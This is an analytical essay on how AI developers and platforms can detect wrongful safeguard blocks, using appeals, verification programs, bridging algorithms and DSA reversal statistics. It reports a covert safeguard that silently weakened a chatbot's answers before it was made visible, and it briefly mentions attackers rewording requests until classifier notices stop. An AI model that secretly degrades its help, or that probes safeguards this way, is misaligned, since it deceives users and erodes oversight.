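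Organisations can build a record more easily than individuals. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators can name expert, independent organisations as *trusted flaggers*, and online platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content. These reports concern misses, but a chatbot developer could set up an equivalent for wrongful blocks. For example, a professional association of biologists could report refusals that obstruct its members' work. That would help the biologists in the example above, provided the association could recognise a request that only pretended to be research. It would do little for the novelist or the user discussing their marriage, who have no organisation to report refusals for them.

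### Agreement between opposed groups

Community Notes also defends against organised raters by looking for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, an approach called *bridging*. *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced the algorithm that does this. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simpler form of bridging, which ranks each item by its approval in the group that likes it least.

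Suppose 80% of the people judging refusals usually want fewer of them and 20% usually want more. In the first group, 95% consider refusal A wrong, compared with 10% in the second. For refusal B, the figures are 70% and 60%. A simple vote puts A first, with 78% against 68%. Ranking each refusal by the lower of its two group figures puts B first, with 60% against 10%, because most of the second group also objects to it. Adding more people with the same views to the first group would change the vote totals but not this second ranking.

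Community Notes does not need to know the groups in advance. It estimates them from past ratings with this model:

rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + f_rater · f_note

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. *μ* is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, and *i_rater* adjusts for how generous or harsh the rater is. The two *f* values place the rater and the note on a scale that usually runs from political left to right, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. *i_note* is the note's remaining appeal after the model accounts for taste and politics. The system normally publishes a note only if *i_note* exceeds 0.40.

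Suppose *μ* is 0.17, the raters are neither generous nor harsh, and equal numbers of them sit at −1 and +1 on the scale. If everyone calls a note helpful, *i_note* is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. If only the raters at +1 do so, the average rating is 0.5 and *i_note* is 0.33, which is too low. (The real algorithm also shrinks all these estimates slightly.)

This protection also holds back helpful notes. Truong and colleagues found that even when every simulated rater was honest, the algorithm left roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes unpublished in most of their tests. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) showed that coordinated raters can still manipulate the algorithm by imitating agreement between opposed groups. In response, X now calculates a second score for each note from only the ratings it asked contributors for, and does not display the note as helpful if the two scores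 differ too much. Attackers can choose which notes to rate but have much less control over which ones X asks about. X also runs other checks for coordination, so the live system may withstand more manipulation than the simulations suggest.

For blocks, bridging would make it harder for adversarial users to sway the result by numbers, since they would all be at the same end of the scale. It would not necessarily help the biologists, because most people in both groups might accept a refusal about pathogens without seeing what is wrong with it, and the few who understand the subject are too scattered to form a group. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still uses a single scale, partly because a model with more scales might find patterns in random noise. Like the method of Dawid and Skene, bridging requires several people to see each blocked conversation.

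### Making lies less effective

The last group of methods aims to limit how much dishonest users can change the model, without trying to identify them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions.

*Corruption-robust* learning methods are designed to work reasonably well as long as an attacker has altered no more than a certain share of the data, whichever examples those are. Some allow for changes to the responses as well as the ratings, while others consider only reversed preferences. In the first row of the complaint table, 97% of the complaints came from rightly blocked users, which is far above the limit of a method that tolerates 10% or even 40% bad data, so such a method would offer no protection.

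A learning method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Ordinary methods fail this test, as an example adapted from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows. Two people influence whether a chatbot gives a cautious answer or a full one. The first values the cautious answer at 0.5 and the full one at 0.75, and the second values them at 0.5 and 0. The cautious answer wins because its total value is higher, 1.0 to 0.75. But if the first person pretends that the cautious answer is worthless to them, the full answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first person gets the answer they prefer, but the real total value falls from 1.0 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

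A strategyproof method, which gives complete protection against strategic misreporting, can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best achievable average satisfaction with *k* raters, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

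Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that uses medians. Suppose five people want a safeguard's strictness set to 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. Both the mean and the median are 5. If the last person claims to want 29, the mean rises to the 9 they wanted, but the median stays at 5. The method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of the responses, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. A rater can then gain only a little by lying, and the gain shrinks as each person supplies more labels.

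The guarantees require that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can adjust each feature independently. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for a chatbot. The method also needs a lot of data from each rater. One part of its error is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of raters and *n* is the number of labels from each, so keeping that part constant with twice as many raters requires four times as many labels from each. A public chatbot has millions of users who each rate only a handful of responses.

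Even a perfectly strategyproof method would reveal only what raters want. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population the model should serve, but blocked users are not representative of that population. If most of the people rating a refusal wanted help with a weapon, the median rater could honestly prefer an answer to the refusal.

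## How appeals work and how they separate honest from dishonest claims

An appeal concerns a single decision, whereas filters and trust scores are ways for a developer to judge users by their feedback as a whole. The user has to learn of the block, file an appeal, and support it with evidence. A reviewer then judges the appeal by some standard, and if the user wins, the company provides a remedy. It may also use the result to correct the safeguard. An appeal can fail at any of these steps, and some failures leave no record.

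### Notice of the block

Users cannot appeal a restriction they do not know about, such as Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard on AI development, which weakened the model's answers. According to the original system card of 9 June 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), the safeguard targeted requests for help with building the most advanced language models, including the systems that train them. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. At that rate, a chatbot with 10,000,000 conversations would give 3,000 weakened answers and receive no appeals about them. The estimate covers every affected request, so we cannot tell from it how many were harmless.

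Anthropic gave up the secrecy a day later. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with the company. From that week, users could see when a flagged request was switched to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and programs that use Claude through its API received a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives two of the company's reasons in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*: its terms forbid using Claude to build competing AI systems, and it does not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States.

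Telling users when a classifier reacts also helps attackers, who can reword a request until the notices stop. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". In the full statement, reposted by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that the visible version would wrongly flag more requests until the classifiers improved, but gave no figures. Making the safeguards visible let researchers complain about mistakes, but it probably also increased the number of mistakes.

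At least one of them, Lambert, thought this was better. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, he wrote that he expected false positives and wanted full access, but could now test Fable in his own work and find out whether it was restricting him. He had lost more trust over the silent manipulation than he would have over an open restriction.

A useful notice also gives a reason. Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to send a specific statement of reasons when they remove the content, make it less visible or suspend an account. The statement must give the facts, the law or contract term that the user allegedly broke, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision. Articles 20, 21 and 23, which govern appeals, apply only to online platforms that also distribute users' content to the public, and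 they exempt most small companies. These rules probably do not cover most blocks by chatbots, because a private chat is not distributed to the public and a refusal removes nothing that the user posted, but they show what a legally enforceable appeal looks like.

Users may miss the reason for a moderation decision even when it is stated. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested an appeal form on people whom volunteer moderators had banned from r/pics, a picture-sharing forum on Reddit with over 29 million members. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form wrote that they did not know why they had been banned, although the ban message gave the reason. The researchers then changed the form to begin by asking users to copy the reason from the message.

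### Why a free claim carries no information

If an appeal consists of ticking a box marked "I did nothing wrong", and the company restores everyone who ticks it, both wrongly blocked users and rightly blocked users who want to carry on will tick it. If all 8,000 blocked users in the invented example do so, 5% of the claims are true. This is the same as the share of blocks that are wrongful, so the reviewer learns nothing from the claims.

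A claim is informative when making it has a cost that deters only users who were rightly blocked. Economists call such a claim a *signal*. Let *V* be the value of getting the account back, *p* the chance that the appeal succeeds and *c* the cost of filing it. A user who weighs these up will appeal if *pV* is greater than *c*. In the table below, *V* is 100 for every user.

| What the appeal requires | Cost to wrongly / rightly blocked user | Chance of success for each | Expected gain for each |
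|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking a box, which the company always believes | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% | 100 / 100 |
| Filling in a form, which the company always believes | 20 / 20 | 100% / 100% | 80 / 80 |
| Filling in a form, which a reviewer then checks | 20 / 20 | 80% / 10% | 60 / −10 |
| Showing a document that only some people have | 10 / 150 | 100% / 100% | 90 / −50 |

An appeal form that nobody checks wastes everyone's time, since wrongly and rightly blocked users both gain from filling it in and the form can't separate them. If the company made the form so long that the effort outweighed the benefit, both groups would give up. Requiring a document does separate them, because a wrongly blocked user already has it, while a rightly blocked user would have to forge it.

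The checked form also works, even though it takes everyone the same effort, because wrongly blocked users succeed more often. Their average effort per successful appeal is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25, compared with 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 for rightly blocked users. To separate the two groups, a form must require less effort per successful appeal from wrongly blocked users, which it cannot do if the reviewer is unable to tell the groups apart.

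This reasoning has limits because users act on the odds they expect, not the true odds. A rightly blocked user who sincerely believes the block was a mistake may expect an 80% chance of success and appeal, while a wrongly blocked user who thinks the company ignores appeals may expect 10% and stay silent. People also value access differently. A would-be weapon maker who values the account at 1,000 would gain 80 on average from filing the checked form, despite a 90% chance of failure. The burden of filing therefore deters people who care little or expect to lose, but not the most determined adversarial users.

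*User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, says that people who appeal usually believe they broke no rules, since deliberate bad actors are unlikely to waste their time. But it also says that when an appeal takes one click, many more people file one even if it is unlikely to succeed. The guide's optimism about appellants is therefore reasonable only where appealing takes some effort.

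### An experiment with friction

Atreja and colleagues tested this on r/pics from April to August 2022. They randomly assigned 880 people who appealed against permanent bans either to Reddit's ordinary process, in which appeals go straight to the moderators, or to one with an extra form. In the second group, a bot hid each appeal until the user had completed the form. The form asked users to explain the rule they had broken, what led them to break it and how they would behave in future, and to pick which of five comments the forum would allow. The median user who finished took less than five minutes.

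| | Ordinary process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals filed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of those seen | 11% | 32% |

Atreja and colleagues ran an experiment in which users who appealed were asked to complete a form. Moderators had 70% fewer appeals to read and granted almost as many. People with stronger cases were also more likely to complete the form. To estimate the strength of a case, the researchers trained a classifier on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from a user's first message. A predicted chance of success that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 40% higher odds of completing the form.

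The form may still have deterred many deserving users. The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the change in the success rate runs from a fall of about 41% to a rise of about 28%. Of the 385 people whose first message was not toxic, 259 gave up. The researchers' fitted curve implies that about a third of people with an even chance of success would abandon the form.

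It is also unclear whether the people who won had been wrongly banned. Moderators told the researchers that they were more likely to reinstate users who apologised and less likely to reinstate those who would not admit a mistake. Someone who broke no rule has nothing to apologise for and cannot easily say what they would do differently. The form may therefore help remorseful users more than wrongly banned ones. That suits moderators who want members who will follow the rules, but a developer who wants to find a safeguard's errors needs a different form.

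Appeals have also become easier to write since the experiment, which Atreja and colleagues finished a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They chose open-ended questions because regret is harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box. Now someone banned from one chatbot can ask another to write a remorseful appeal, and honest users who want to describe events in their own words may do more work than dishonest ones.

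Appealing also takes more effort for some honest users than for others. The form was only in English, and the researchers note that people with another first language may have found it harder. They collected no demographic information, so they could not check. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2025) studied people in fields such as activism, sex work and sex education whom Instagram and TikTok had removed, and found loopholes in the platforms' automated appeals that leave room for discrimination. Users whom a safeguard often misjudges also have to appeal more often. If each appeal took 20 units of effort, a biologist who appealed against eight wrongful blocks would spend 160.

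### Proof of identity and profession

Requiring documents can separate honest from dishonest appeals better than requiring effort. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) opens with Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended while it had a policy requiring real names. An official document is a strong signal under such a rule, because someone with an unusual real name can provide one much more easily than someone with an invented name. Few blocks by a chatbot depend on such a simple fact. For example, a security tester and a criminal may ask for a working exploit in identical words.

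AI companies now deal with this by verifying some users in advance. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes Claude's cybersecurity safeguards for approved professionals on paid plans. It has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity, description of security work | Two days |
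| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Proof of authority to test such systems, and of a need that Red Team Access does not meet | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certifications, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. A genuine firm already has most of this, while a criminal would need a year and two accomplices to put it together. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

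A rejected application is poor evidence that the applicant lied, because some honest people can't qualify whatever proof they offer. For example, a researcher who works alone and wants an exploit to test on their own server can apply only for Defense Access, but Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access. An earlier version of Anthropic's page also listed grounds for rejection unrelated to honesty, including the legal environment in which an organisation operates and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

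Unlike an appeal, verification establishes who a person is without examining any particular block. A qualified tester can still misuse the model, so Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must pass a government ID check, and since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a physical security key to keep access.

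A company can also deter lying by punishing it. Under OpenAI's terms for organisations in the programme, false or misleading information in an application is a material breach of contract. Suppose a liar has a one-in-five chance of being caught and would then lose something worth 600. The expected penalty is 120, more than the 100 that access is worth, and an honest applicant faces no penalty. But the same terms treat failing to report changed information as a breach, so an honest but careless applicant is also at risk.

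Identity checks also produce errors. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April said they had to move to a new account because their work email did not qualify for the stronger security settings. They passed the identity check, then repeatedly saw a message that either their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. This is one person's report, but it shows how a vague notice can leave someone with the right documents unable to tell which problem to fix.

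Age checks are a simpler case of the same approach. ChatGPT estimates users' ages and applies stricter settings to those it classifies as minors. Adults who are misclassified can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. This is easy for most adults and harder for children. However, a child may borrow a parent's document, and some adults will accept the stricter settings rather than share their own.

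### Reviewers and the standards they apply

A user banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate. People who object to a warning send an email, and members of a suspended organisation can press a button to request a review. Anthropic's help page gives no deadline or standard of review. OpenAI also accepts appeals from people whose accounts it has deactivated. In general, filing an appeal takes little effort and requires no proof, so the process depends on how well reviewers can tell honest appeals from dishonest ones.

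Banned Claude users can still export their data, which could give them a record of what they wrote. However, Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation, so some users may have to defend a conversation they can no longer read.

Platforms covered by Article 20 of the Digital Services Act must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They must handle each complaint diligently, reverse decisions that prove unfounded and explain the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and a platform may not decide complaints by automation alone. Users seem to want human review. According to Atreja and colleagues, people who write appeals often ask for it.

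A human reviewer who repeats the original check may repeat its mistake. TSPA notes that some companies give reviewers little more information than the first decision used, to keep the two stages consistent. Others let users add context, which may be false but can expose an error. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes a post that quoted statements denying the Armenian genocide. Meta removed it, but a majority of the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, found that the post was condemning hatred and that Meta's rules allowed it. On the Board's recommendation, Meta agreed to let users explain in an appeal that their post falls under such an exception. A user can easily write "I was condemning it" even when that is false, but the reviewer then knows what to look for in the post.

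Reviewers also need to know whether they are judging the request or the classifier, because only judgments of the request help to count wrongful blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many were harmless. Anthropic still blocks a *safety margin* of very likely benign requests as a precaution. Suppose a patient appeals because Fable 5 would not interpret a blood test. A reviewer who asks whether the request was harmful will reverse the block, while one who asks whether the classifier worked as Anthropic intended will uphold it.

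*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment on how the design of an appeal affects people's experience of it. The experiment compared several forms of appeal against a social media platform's decision and found no difference in how fair participants considered the process. Participants who could write an explanation used it to defend their behaviour, add context and question the platform's policies. A developer who counted every such explanation as a report of a false positive would therefore count some disagreements about the rules as errors by the safeguard.

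The participants responded to hypothetical scenarios, and nothing they wrote could change the outcome. Atreja and colleagues point out that people's satisfaction with a process can depend on whether they win. The experiment therefore suggests that a better form does little to console people who lose, but it does not show whether a better form would help people who could win.

### Remedies and repeated appeals

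A successful appeal against a ban restores something valuable, but an appeal against a milder block has little to restore. If Claude wrongly ends a chat, the user can start another, so winning an appeal might be worth only 5 to them. If the effort of filing is equivalent to losing 20, they would not appeal even if they were sure to win. The same is true of most refusals, so appeals may reveal errors in bans but almost none of the errors in everyday refusals.

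Reviewers make mistakes too, which is a reason to allow second appeals. Suppose each review independently reverses 80% of wrongful blocks and 10% of rightful ones. With two attempts, 96% of wrongly blocked users win, along with 19% of rightly blocked ones. With 20 attempts, almost every wrongly blocked user wins, but so do 88% of rightly blocked ones. Free and unlimited appeals would eventually restore nearly everyone, so winning would be little evidence that a block was wrong. In practice, a second reviewer with the same training and information will often make the same error, so extra attempts help wrongly blocked users less than in this calculation.

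The Digital Services Act limits repeated unfounded complaints without charging for each complaint. Under Article 23, a platform must warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, then suspend processing of their complaints for a reasonable period. It must consider how many they submitted, what share were unfounded, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what they intended. The word "manifestly" protects people who are sincerely wrong, but also adversarial users who can write a plausible complaint.

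Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that is certified by a national regulator and issues non-binding decisions. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user has to repay the platform's costs only if they clearly acted in bad faith. Obvious abusers therefore risk more than honest users, who risk very little, as recommended in the payoff table. But this also gives the platform a reason to concede doubtful cases, because defending a correct decision may cost more than reversing it.

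### Whether the outcome reaches the training data

Restoring an account on appeal does not correct the safeguard that suspended it. When Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible, it asked people to report mistaken flags through a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down on the switch to the weaker model, or an appeal form for API requests. It said these reports "help us tune these classifiers", but did not explain how or say whether anyone checks the reports before using them.

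Even when a reviewer checks every appeal, most of the reversals can be wrong if too many rightly blocked users appeal. Suppose all 8,000 blocked users in the invented example appeal to a reviewer who reverses 80% of wrongful blocks and 10% of rightful ones. The reviewer overturns 320 of the 400 wrongful blocks and 760 of the 7,600 rightful ones. If a developer then trained a classifier on the overturned cases as examples of permitted use, about 70% of the labels would be wrong. If the burden of filing had kept all the rightly blocked users from appealing, the same reviewer would have produced only correct labels.

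Over several weeks in the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail and consulting experts inside and outside the company. It then used those rules to create new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%, and the new classifier still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use requests. Anthropic invited users to keep sending feedback, but did not say how much of the improvement, if any, had come from their appeals.

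## What reversal rates and complaint counts measure

Few companies publish what happens in individual appeals, but several publish totals. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. In the same six months, very large online services in the European Union reversed 39% of the complaints whose outcomes they disclosed, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 70% for one class of decisions about hate speech. (The centre is one of the independent bodies that hear disputes under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, or DSA.)

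These percentages describe different decisions, which different people chose to dispute and different reviewers judged. They are therefore not error rates, and they don't show that Anthropic is the most accurate.

| Decisions under dispute | Who reviewed them | Disputes | Reversed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans from Claude | Anthropic | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| Moderation by very large services in the EU | The services themselves | 45.3 million | 17.7 million | 39.1% |
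| Reported hate speech that platforms left up | Appeals Centre Europe | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |

### A rate for misses

The 70% reversal rate covers the 1,433 cases in which someone had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had left it up. The centre decided whether the platform's own rules forbade the post, so each reversal meant that the platform had missed a violation, not that it had wrongly blocked a post. When users disputed the removal of their own posts as hate speech, the centre sided with them in 35 of 77 cases, or 45%.

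The 70% is a share of disputed decisions, not of all hate speech. GCN's *Social media platforms fail to remove 70% of hate speech content* reported that platforms do not remove 70% of the content that people report as hate speech, but the count excluded posts that platforms had removed. Suppose users reported 100,000 posts, and the platforms rightly removed 95,000, wrongly left up 1,006 and rightly left up the other 3,994. If campaigners disputed all 1,006 wrong decisions and 427 of the correct decisions to leave posts up, the centre would overturn 70% of the disputed decisions, although the platforms had missed only about 1% of the hate speech.

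Campaigners filed many of the real cases. Three civil society organisations that monitor hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes the centre reviewed about content that platforms had left up, and the centre overturned 68% of those decisions. Groups that know the rules and look for violations should win often. Thomas Hughes, the centre's chief executive, told Courthouse News that the centre's data point to patterns and that regulators must judge whether a platform has a systemic problem (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*).

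Bodies like the centre also report much higher rates, partly because platforms do not send them the disputed material. Without it, the centre can decide for the user by default, as it did in 7,378 of its 10,285 decisions. Counting these default decisions as losses would raise the platforms' overall loss rate from 59% to 88%. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the rate at User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, was 84.4% across all concluded cases and 72.1% in those with a substantive review. Both lead authors work for User Rights.

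The figures for bans are especially weak because so much material is missing. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but by the end of March 2026 it had obtained the content it needed for fewer than 150 of them. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. If platforms were more willing to supply content that supported their decisions, the rate among the suspensions it couldn't review could be much higher.

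### What goes into the 39%

The breakdown by service in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives reason to doubt its description of the reversal rate as the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate. Among the services with the most complaints, the rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search recorded 17.8 million complaints but didn't disclose how many it reversed, so the 39% reversal rate excludes them. For the longer period since the law began to apply, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million appealed decisions, of which platforms reversed 30%.

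A reversal does not always mean the original decision was wrong. A marketplace may remove a product because the seller has not supplied a safety certificate, then restore it when the certificate arrives. The DSA also lets people complain when a platform leaves up something they reported, so the complaint count includes both alleged wrongful blocks and alleged failures to act.

The rate also depends on which complaints a company counts. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, covers 153 appeals from people whose earlier reports had not led to the action they wanted. Automattic approved one, rejected eight and classified 144 as invalid. The approval rate is 0.7% if all the appeals are counted and 11% if only the valid ones are.

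YouTube could raise its reversal rate without correcting any more mistakes. It decided 7.0 million complaints, reversed about 670,000 decisions, and issued 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints. If suspensions had kept out three million of the complaints that failed, the same 670,000 reversals would have produced a rate of about 17% instead of 9.6%.

Platforms rank differently by their self-reported accuracy than by their reversal rates. The DSA requires them to report the *precision* of their automated moderation, meaning the share of its blocks that are correct. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these figures for eight platforms. YouTube reported the lowest precision, 86.35%, while TikTok reported 97.6%. By these figures, YouTube's automated blocks were wrong more than five times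 as often as TikTok's (13.65% against 2.4%), yet TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints and YouTube in only 9.6%.

Reversals can still help check such claims. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, and in the same half-year it reported taking 258.7 million moderation actions on its own initiative. If every reversal corrected one of those actions, at least 2.8% of them were wrong, slightly more than the 2.4% implied by its precision figure. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the precision figure covers only automated moderation, while the reversals include human decisions and probably some decisions to leave posts up.

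The number of actions is uncertain too. Trujillo and colleagues found only 169.2 million such actions by TikTok in the EU's public database, which should match TikTok's report. Dividing by that number would raise the minimum from 2.8% to 4.2%. All eight platforms had substantial inconsistencies of this kind. The European Commission discussed them with the companies on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

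### The theory of selected disputes

Legal scholars have long faced the same problem with lawsuits, since the cases that reach trial are not typical of all disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed the best-known explanation in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant each estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning. They settle unless they disagree by enough to make a trial worthwhile:

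(Pp − Pd) · J > C

Here *Pp* and *Pd* are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of that chance, *J* is the amount at stake, and *C* is how much more a trial would cost the two sides together than a settlement. If 1,000 is at stake and a trial would cost an extra 400, the two sides go to court only if their estimates differ by more than 40 percentage points.

In a clear case, both sides might put the plaintiff's chance of winning near 95%, so they settle. In a close case, small differences in how they read the facts can lead the plaintiff to expect a 75% chance and the defendant 25%, which makes settlement harder, so the cases that reach trial are mainly close ones. As both sides get better at judging cases, the plaintiff's win rate at trial approaches 50%, however strong or weak the settled cases were.

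An invented comparison shows what this would mean for blocks. Two companies each block 10,000 users, and only close cases reach a formal decision.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly right, so the user gives up | 9,900 | 6,000 |
| Clearly wrong, so the company gives way informally | 0 | 3,000 |
| Close, and right | 50 | 500 |
| Close, and wrong | 50 | 500 |
| Reversal rate in formal decisions | 50% | 50% |
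| Wrongful-block share | 0.5% | 35% |

The 50% prediction depends on the strong assumptions that both sides are equally well informed, make unbiased estimates, have the same amount at stake and can settle. A company that fears one defeat will encourage thousands of similar claims has more to lose than the plaintiff. It will settle more of the cases it might lose, and plaintiffs will win fewer than half of the remaining trials. Steven Shavell showed in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) that when one side knows more than the other, the model can produce any win rate. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that selection is usually partial, so a change in win rates can still carry some information about the law or the cases.

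An appeal to the company that imposed the block violates most of these assumptions. The company is both a party and the judge, nobody negotiates a settlement, and filing is so easy that users with hopeless cases can try. We therefore have no reason to expect a rate near 50%, and Anthropic's 3% doesn't count against the theory. Apple's rate for terminated App Store accounts was similarly low. *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026) reports 8 reversals from 370 appeals, or 2.2%.

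The independent bodies are closer to a court because a platform can concede a case before they decide it. Eder and colleagues report that platforms conceded 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, but one platform conceded more than half of its cases and another only about 2%. A platform that concedes its obvious mistakes leaves mainly harder cases for the reviewers, so they will rule against it less often than against an equally error-prone platform that concedes nothing.

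Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed, and the closeness of this rate to Priest and Klein's prediction may be a coincidence. Users pay nothing to file, and platforms failed to supply the content in about two thirds of the removal cases. The rate also varied widely by policy, from none of 12 removals for misinformation to 65% of 100 removals for restricted goods and services.

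### What Anthropic's figures establish

Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it banned, so readers can compare reversals with total bans as well as with appeals. The figures below come from Anthropic (2025) for 2024, the previously cited page for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals ÷ appeals | Reversals ÷ bans |
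|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

If every reversal in the second half of 2025 corrected a wrongful ban from that period, at least 1,700 of the 1.45 million bans, or about 0.12%, were wrongful. That minimum could be slightly too high if Anthropic restored some users as a second chance or if some reversals concerned earlier bans.

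The figures provide no useful ceiling. Suppose Anthropic decided every appeal and never made a mistake, so that the 50,300 users whose appeals failed had all deserved their bans. Nothing is known about the 1,398,000 accounts that did not appeal. If all those bans were wrongful, the share would be (1,700 + 1,398,000) ÷ 1,450,000, or 96.5%. Nobody would believe that figure, but only outside knowledge rules it out. (If some users appealed more than once, even more accounts were silent.)

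To estimate the number of wrongful bans from the floor of 1,700, one would need to know what share of wrongly banned users appeal and win, then divide 1,700 by that share.

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal and win | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,400 | 0.23% |
| 10% | 17,000 | 1.2% |
| 3.6% | 47,000 | 3.3% |
| 1% | 170,000 | 12% |

The third row is based on the assumption that wrongly banned users appeal at the same rate as everyone else and always win. The 3.3% reversal rate equals the wrongful-block share only under those conditions. Nothing in the complaint formula implies that the appeal rates are equal, and if reviewers reject some valid appeals, the estimate would be higher.

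The appeal rate changed little overall as bans increased, from about 3.3 appeals per 100 bans in the second half of 2024 to about 3.5 in the first half of 2026. It was higher in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic (2025) counted 35,000 appeals and 690,000 bans, or 5.1 per 100.

The reversal rate changed far more. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals almost 25-fold, so the floor, which is reversals as a share of bans, tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or they may have caught up on older cases. Anthropic counts appeals received, not appeals decided, so a backlog would lower the rate in one period and raise it in the next.

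The bans also have different causes. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its Usage Policy, breaches of its terms of service, and accounts created from unsupported locations, but its published total does not separate them. If ten million of the bans in early 2026 were for unsupported locations and all 42,000 reversals concerned the other 1.4 million, the floor for that smaller group would be 3%, about eight times the overall figure.

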